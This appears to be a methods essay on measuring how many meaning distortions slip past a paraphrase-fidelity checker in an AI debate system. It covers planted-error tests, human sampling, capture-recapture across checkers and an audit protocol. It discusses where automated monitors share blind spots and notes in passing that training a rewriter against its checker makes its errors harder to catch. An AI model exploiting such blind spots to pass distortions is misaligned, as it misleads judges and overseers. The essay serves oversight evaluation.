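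### Adding a check to the 1,000 sentences

In the running example, the checker lets through 0.9 of the 18 distortions in the 900 plain sentences and 18 of the 30 in the 100 hedged ones. Suppose the developer adds a second check and rejects a paraphrase if either check flags it, and that the two checks err independently within each type of sentence.

One candidate is a second model that misses 5 per cent of the distortions in plain sentences and 50 per cent of those in hedged ones. It leaves 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.05, in plain sentences and 18 × 0.5, or 9, in hedged ones, for a total of about 9. The other candidate is a rule that catches 80 per cent of the distortions in hedged sentences and none in plain ones. It leaves all 0.9 in plain sentences and 18 × 0.2, or 3.6, in hedged ones, for a total of 4.5.

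False alarms change the comparison. The rewriter produces 952 faithful paraphrases, 882 of plain sentences and 70 of hedged ones. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the 952, while the rule wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the 70 paraphrases of hedged sentences, in which the rewriter has often replaced one acceptable hedge with another. These rates, like the others in the example, are invented.

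| Checks | Distortions that reach the judge | Faithful paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First checker only | 18.9 | 29 |
| First checker and second model | 9.0 | 56 |
| First checker and rule | 4.5 | 42 |
| All three | 1.8 | 69 |

The second model stops 10 more distortions but raises 28 more false alarms, while the rule stops 14 more distortions and raises 14 more false alarms. The rule would have to reject about 60 per cent of the faithful hedged paraphrases to raise as many false alarms per distortion stopped as the second model. But the rule's false alarms all fall on hedged sentences. If one debater wrote 80 of the 100 hedged sentences, about 11 of the rule's 14 extra false alarms would affect that debater's arguments, which penalises caution in a different way.

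The rule also depends less on the assumption that its misses are independent of the first checker's. It misses 6 of the 30 distortions in hedged sentences, so even if the first checker misses the same 6, only 6.9 distortions reach the judge in total. The second model misses 15, and if the first checker misses all of those too, 15.9 reach the judge and the second model has helped very little.

A weak check can therefore be a good second check. On its own, the rule would let through 24 distortions, more than the first checker does, but it catches most of the ones the first checker misses.

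The same reasoning applies when choosing between two models for the second check. Suppose one candidate is a stronger relative of the first checker and misses only 12 of the 30 distortions in hedged sentences, but the first checker misses all 12 as well. The other candidate is the weaker model from the table, which misses 15 independently of the first checker. The relative is better on its own, but as a second check it leaves 12 distortions undetected, while the weaker model leaves 9.

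The weaker model keeps this advantage only if it shares fewer than 12 of its 15 misses with the first checker. Sharing 12 corresponds to a phi of 0.41, and the average phi between models on Kohli's main entailment dataset was 0.39. Some of that average reflects differences in item difficulty, so the overlap within hedged sentences could be lower. But if it is as high as the average, the weaker model leaves almost as many distortions undetected as the stronger relative, and the developer gains almost nothing by choosing a different family.

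## How can one measure what both models miss?

A person can review the paraphrases that a checker rejects and decide whether each rejection was correct, but nothing in the records distinguishes a distortion that the checker accepts from a faithful paraphrase. In the 1,000-sentence example, the developer could inspect the 29 distortions that the checker rejected but would have no list of the 19 that it accepted.

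A team can estimate how many errors both models miss by planting known errors, having people review a sample of accepted paraphrases, comparing what two checkers flag, or using more models to confirm the verdicts. Only the human review gives an estimate that doesn't depend on which errors the models share.

### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, the team deliberately changes the meaning of some paraphrases and counts how many of them the checker accepts. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, ran such a test with two evaluator models. Klein needed edits that changed one feature of a text, such as whether a review contained a negation, and nothing else. A Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compared each original with its edit, without knowing which was which, and Klein kept an edit only if both models approved it.

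Klein could compare the verdicts with crowd workers' labels for 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. By those labels, 94 per cent of the pairs that both models accepted were correct, compared with 83 per cent of all pairs. The models also rejected half of the good edits. The 94 per cent figure depends on how many of the edits failed. Both models accepted 16 per cent of the failed edits, so if half of all edits had failed, only about 76 per cent of the accepted pairs would have been correct.

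Klein then planted 50 further errors of each kind in edits that both models had already accepted. The table shows the results for product reviews in which the original edit had added or removed a negation. The last column shows the two models' separate rates multiplied together.

| Planted error | Qwen accepts (%) | gpt-oss accepts (%) | Both accept (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
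| Opinion reversed | 8 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18 | 68 | 16 | 12 |
| Words garbled | 12 | 32 | 10 | 4 |
| Minor fact changed | 76 | 88 | 70 | 67 |

The two models accepted the same errors more often than their separate rates would predict, although the first row is based on only three reviews. Some of this overlap comes from weak planted errors, since most of the reversals that passed changed one aspect of a mixed review and not its overall opinion.

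Across three sets of texts, 52 to 88 per cent of the minor fact changes passed both models. This was partly by design, because Klein's rule allows minor changes of meaning and some of the planted ones were trivial. The changes of strength that the models accepted are more worrying for a debate. Klein's rule forbade such changes in product reviews, but gpt-oss-120b, which had proposed them itself, still accepted most of them.

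*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates the writing of such tests. Claude Opus 5 reads an evaluator's instructions, code and sample inputs, identifies what the evaluator must do well, and writes recipes that pair a change to a text with its expected effect on the score. It then writes test cases from the recipes. Using a panel of three verdicts, GPT-5.2 judges whether each recipe suits the evaluator, whether the new text makes the intended change, and whether the expected effect follows.

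Only about 57 per cent of the candidate cases were valid on all three counts. About a fifth of the recipes were unsuitable, and 29 per cent of the cases written from the suitable ones failed to make the intended change. Invalid cases would spoil a test of a fidelity checker. If a "planted error" leaves the meaning intact, the checker is right to accept it, but the test counts this as a miss.

The valid cases ranked 11 models as faithfulness evaluators in much the same order as FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels (a rank correlation of 0.85). The correlation was 0.10 for an earlier tool that used a fixed list of recipes. Generated tests could therefore help a team choose between checkers, but they don't measure how often the chosen checker will miss a real distortion. Nobody has checked the GPT-5.2 panel's decisions against human ones.

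### Why planted errors are easier to catch

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, compared planted errors with natural ones. Their company's system scores a model's answers to questions about a database and withholds the doubtful ones. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. For the four kinds that depended on an evaluator model, the system withheld 70 to 90 per cent of the altered answers. It withheld only 43.7 per cent of the model's own wrong answers and 35.7 per cent of its correct ones, so it barely distinguished natural errors from correct work. Venkat and Anjali advise developers to report results for both planted and natural errors.

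Planted errors differ from a rewriter's own. Whoever plants an error recognises it as one, while a rewriter often distorts a text through changes that it treats as harmless. A planted error is also usually the only error in a text. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests error detection in mathematical models, contrasts such isolated errors with natural ones, which often overlap and vary in severity. Training the rewriter against the checker makes the difference larger.

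The mix of planted errors is also likely to be unrepresentative. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted equal numbers of four types of error in scientific papers and acknowledges that real papers may contain a different mix. Removing bad test cases can distort the mix further. *FLAWS* (2025) also planted errors in papers, and one of its filtering steps removed nearly all the errors of one type.

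If the planted errors don't match the rewriter's usual mix, a team can correct the result by weighting the miss rate for each type of error by how often the rewriter makes it. In the 1,000-sentence example, the rewriter made 18 plain distortions and 30 hedged ones, and weighting by those counts would have raised the planted test's overall miss rate from 10.5 per cent to the true 39 per cent. This works only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones of the same type, and people have to read the rewriter's output to work out the weights.

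### Reading what the checker accepted

If people read 300 randomly chosen paraphrases that the checker accepted, they might find no distortions. If a share p of all accepted paraphrases were distorted, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the distortion rate. At any higher rate, more than 95 per cent of such samples would contain at least one distortion. A common shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide 3 by the sample size. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

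| Paraphrases read, no distortion found | 95% upper bound on the distortion rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even at the upper bound of 1 per cent, about a third of 40-sentence debates would contain at least one distortion. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who reports zero events should also say how thoroughly they looked. If the readers notice only 80 per cent of distortions, the bound from 300 clean paraphrases rises to about 1.25 per cent.

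A random sample also contains few of the sentences most likely to be distorted. In the running example, about 27 of 300 accepted paraphrases would come from hedged sentences. Even if all 27 were faithful, the distortion rate for hedged sentences could still be as high as 10.5 per cent. A team should therefore read more paraphrases of sentences that contain a hedge or a quantifier such as "most", because a rewriter can change these words without making the text look wrong.

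Suppose the team reads 200 hedged and 100 plain paraphrases instead. At the example's rates, about 41 of the 300 would be distorted, or 14 per cent. That is far above the true rate among accepted paraphrases, about 1.9 per cent, because the sample contains too many hedged sentences. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives the same warning about 500 translations chosen to include many risky ones. The team has to weight each group by its share of all accepted paraphrases:

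overall rate = (hedged share × hedged rate) + (plain share × plain rate)

The estimated distortion rate here is 0.091 × 20.5 per cent + 0.909 × 0.1 per cent, or about 1.9 per cent. This estimate is about as precise as one from 1,260 randomly chosen paraphrases. But the team learns less about plain sentences, which make up most of the debate. Even if all 100 of the plain paraphrases checked were faithful, the distortion rate for plain sentences could still be 3 per cent.

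### When readers disagree

Readers will not always agree on what counts as a distortion. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups marked the errors in the same summaries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their marks overlapped by only 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the length of the summaries and how exactly the marks had to match. People agree more when the question is narrower. For *FLAWS*, annotators judged whether a model had correctly identified a known error, and disagreed on 11 per cent of 285 cases.

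Readers in a debate audit should therefore answer specific questions: which text is worded with more certainty, which covers more cases, whether either contains a reason or condition that the other lacks, and whether the difference could affect the question in dispute. Two people should answer separately, without seeing the checker's verdict, and a third can settle their disagreements.

The team should still report the disagreements, because a third opinion doesn't make an ambiguous sentence clear. If both readers find a distortion in 2 of 300 paraphrases and only one reader does in another 9, the distortion rate is between 0.7 and 3.7 per cent, depending on how one counts the 9 disputed cases. If a disputed sentence matters to the outcome of a live debate, the safest course is to have the rewriter try again from the original or to show the judge the disputed words.

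Careless readers can also report distortions that aren't there. If they wrongly flag 2 per cent of faithful paraphrases, a random sample of 300 from the running example will yield about 6 false alarms and 6 real distortions. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) shows how to correct for an imperfect test whose error rates are known. A team can estimate its readers' error rates by adding planted errors and unaltered copies of the originals to the sample.

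### Comparing the flags of two checkers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, known as capture-recapture, works with two checkers in place of two catches. Suppose one checker flags 40 distortions and the other flags 30, with 24 in common, and people have confirmed that every flag is correct. The second checker found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 per cent. If it finds 60 per cent of all distortions, its 30 finds imply a total of 50:

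total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together, the checkers found 46 different distortions (40 + 30 − 24), which leaves an estimated 4 that both missed. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate how many deaths are missing from both official and church records. The formula multiplies the number found only by the first source by the number found only by the second, then divides by the number found by both. Here that gives 16 × 6 / 24 = 4.

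The calculation assumes that the checkers find distortions independently. If the same distortions are easy for both checkers to find, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. Suppose, for example, that the rewriter also removed 30 hedges and neither checker could detect the removals. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, so the estimate would still be 4 unseen distortions, when the true number was 34.

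Milder correlation also makes the estimate too low. In the running example, the second model misses 5 per cent of distortions in plain sentences and 50 per cent in hedged ones. The first checker would flag about 29 of the 48 distortions and the second model about 32, with 22 flagged by both. The formula then gives a total of 42, which implies 3 unseen distortions instead of the actual 9. Calculating separately for plain and hedged sentences gives the correct total of 48. But if the first checker also misses everything that the second model misses in hedged sentences, the separate calculation for those sentences gives 15 distortions instead of the actual 30.

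More checkers help only up to a point. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that measuring the dependence between sources always requires at least one more source. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for usable estimates in software inspection. But adding checkers cannot reveal a distortion that they all miss, and on Kohli's main entailment test all nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items.

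False alarms instead raise the estimate. If 5 of the first checker's 40 flags were false alarms that the second checker didn't share, the estimate should be 35 × 30 / 24, or about 44 instead of 50. A plausible total could therefore come from two large errors that cancel out.

### Making people the second catch

The independence problem disappears if people reading a random sample take the place of the second checker. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, developed this approach to count cancer recurrences in Georgia, where the existing reports both missed cases and included false ones. Applied to paraphrases, their estimate is:

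total distortions = (number of flags × share of flags that are correct) + (distortions found among unflagged paraphrases / share of unflagged paraphrases read)

Suppose the running example had 10,000 sentences, with 480 distortions and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. The checker would flag about 577 paraphrases. If people read a random tenth of all the paraphrases, they would read about 58 flagged ones and find that half were real distortions. They would also find about 19 distortions among the unflagged ones. The estimated total is 577 × 0.5 + 19 / 0.1, or about 480 distortions, of which the checker missed about 190, or 40 per cent.

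This works even if the checkers' errors are closely correlated, because people read a random sample of the paraphrases. A team with several checkers can treat a flag from any of them as a flag from one combined checker. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions for the medical version of this method. For a debate, these conditions mean the team should draw the sample after the checker has finished, match each reader's answer to the checker's verdict, have nearly everything in the sample read, and use accurate readers.

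Comparing two checkers' flags takes little effort and is still useful as a warning. If the flags overlap very little, many distortions are probably getting through. The team learns little from a large overlap, because two good checkers and two checkers with the same blind spots can both produce it.

### Asking more models

In *PTEB*, Gemma gave its own paraphrases of English sentences an average of 4.26 out of 5 for similarity in meaning, and three models from other families gave them averages of 4.22, 4.52 and 4.68. These scores suggest that Gemma did not favour its own paraphrases, but they are not evidence against errors that all four models missed.

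No human raters checked the English paraphrases. Paraphrases with an average score of 4.26 could also contain small changes throughout, since the rating prompt described scores from 3.1 to 4.0 as "very similar with minor differences". A model might well give a score of 4 or above to a paraphrase that omits the original's "may". In an earlier comparison with human similarity ratings, the models did worst on sentences of 20 words or more, which are common in arguments.

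People did rate 400 paraphrases in eight other languages. The average score was 4.05, which again hid some serious failures. In Hausa, 13 per cent of the pairs scored 0. In French, which models usually handle well, only 84 per cent of the pairs reached 3, which the researchers had set as an acceptable average for a language. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also flagged human ratings that differed from their own by more than 2 points, for the researchers to review. The researchers rejected only one rater, who had also failed simple test questions, so the review probably had little effect on the results. But in a fidelity audit, such a filter could remove readers who notice what the models miss.

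A second model's acceptance may be only weak evidence that a paraphrase is faithful. In the running example, about 20 per cent of the hedged paraphrases that the first checker accepts are distorted. When the second model also accepts a paraphrase, the chance of distortion falls to 11 per cent if the two models' misses are independent. It falls only to 18 per cent if the first checker misses every distortion that the second misses.

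Models are more useful for choosing what people should check. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, a panel of models caught 97.4 per cent of the translation errors the author had marked, but more than a third of its flags were on translations the author considered valid. A team could have people read everything such a panel flags, as long as they also read a random sample of what it passes.

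Measuring against a model's labels is riskier. Venkat and Anjali had a model decide which database answers were correct. When they rebuilt the labelling procedure and ran it again on the same answers, measured accuracy rose from 72.9 to 82.6 per cent.

### A protocol for one team

The following test uses 100 debates of about 40 sentences each. These sample sizes are suggestions based on the calculations above. No published study has tried the whole procedure on a debate system.

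1. Fix the rewriter, the checker and their prompts. Run the debates and save every original, paraphrase and verdict, including rejected attempts.
2. Use a word list to separate originals that contain a hedge or quantifier from plain ones. Sort the originals, not the paraphrases, because the rewriter may have deleted the word.
3. Draw 300 accepted paraphrases at random from each group, and 100 rejected ones. If a tenth of the 4,000 sentences contain a hedge or quantifier, about 350 of their paraphrases will be available.
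4. Add 50 planted errors and 50 unaltered originals to test the readers. Shuffle everything, hide the verdicts, and have two people answer the specific questions about each pair. A third person settles disagreements.
5. Take paraphrases that the readers found faithful and plant 50 errors of each of six kinds, one error per paraphrase: hedge removed, hedge added, quantifier changed, number made vaguer, claim reversed, and reason dropped. Copy the rewriter's own distortions where the audit has found any. Have two people confirm that each change alters the meaning, then run the checker on the 300 altered paraphrases and on unaltered copies.
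6. Run a checker from another family on all the paraphrases, have people confirm the flags, and estimate the total from the overlap, separately for each group.

If readers find no distortions in a group of 300, the upper bound on that group's distortion rate is 1 per cent. If the checker catches all 50 planted errors of one kind, the upper bound on its miss rate for that kind is about 6 per cent. At one minute per pair, the audit in steps 3 and 4 would take each reader a little over 13 hours.

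The team should report at least the following figures. The last column gives the values for the running example, assuming a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

| Figure | How to obtain it | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted share of accepted paraphrases | Audit, weighted by group | About 2% |
| Same share for hedged or quantified sentences | Audit of that group | About 21% |
| Checker's miss rate on real distortions | Missed distortions / all distortions | 39% |
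| False-alarm rate | Audit of rejected paraphrases | 3% |
| Planted errors accepted | Planted test, by kind | 5% in plain sentences, 60% in hedged ones |
| Total estimated from overlap | Two checkers, by group | 33 to 48 per 1,000 sentences (true figure 48) |
| Readers' disagreements and error rates | Separate answers, test pairs | Not specified |

The range for the overlap estimate depends on how many errors in hedged sentences both checkers miss. A team would see only one estimate and should treat it as a likely minimum.

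Each rate needs a confidence interval that accounts for similarities between sentences from the same debate. Venkat and Anjali had the same problem with questions about the same database, and recalculated their main results by resampling whole databases. Researchers studying debate can resample whole debates. They should also record whether each distortion made the claim stronger or weaker and which debater it helped.

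The results apply only to the models, prompts and subjects that the team tested. The team should repeat the audit when the subject changes or after further training, and keep the audited sentences out of the training data.
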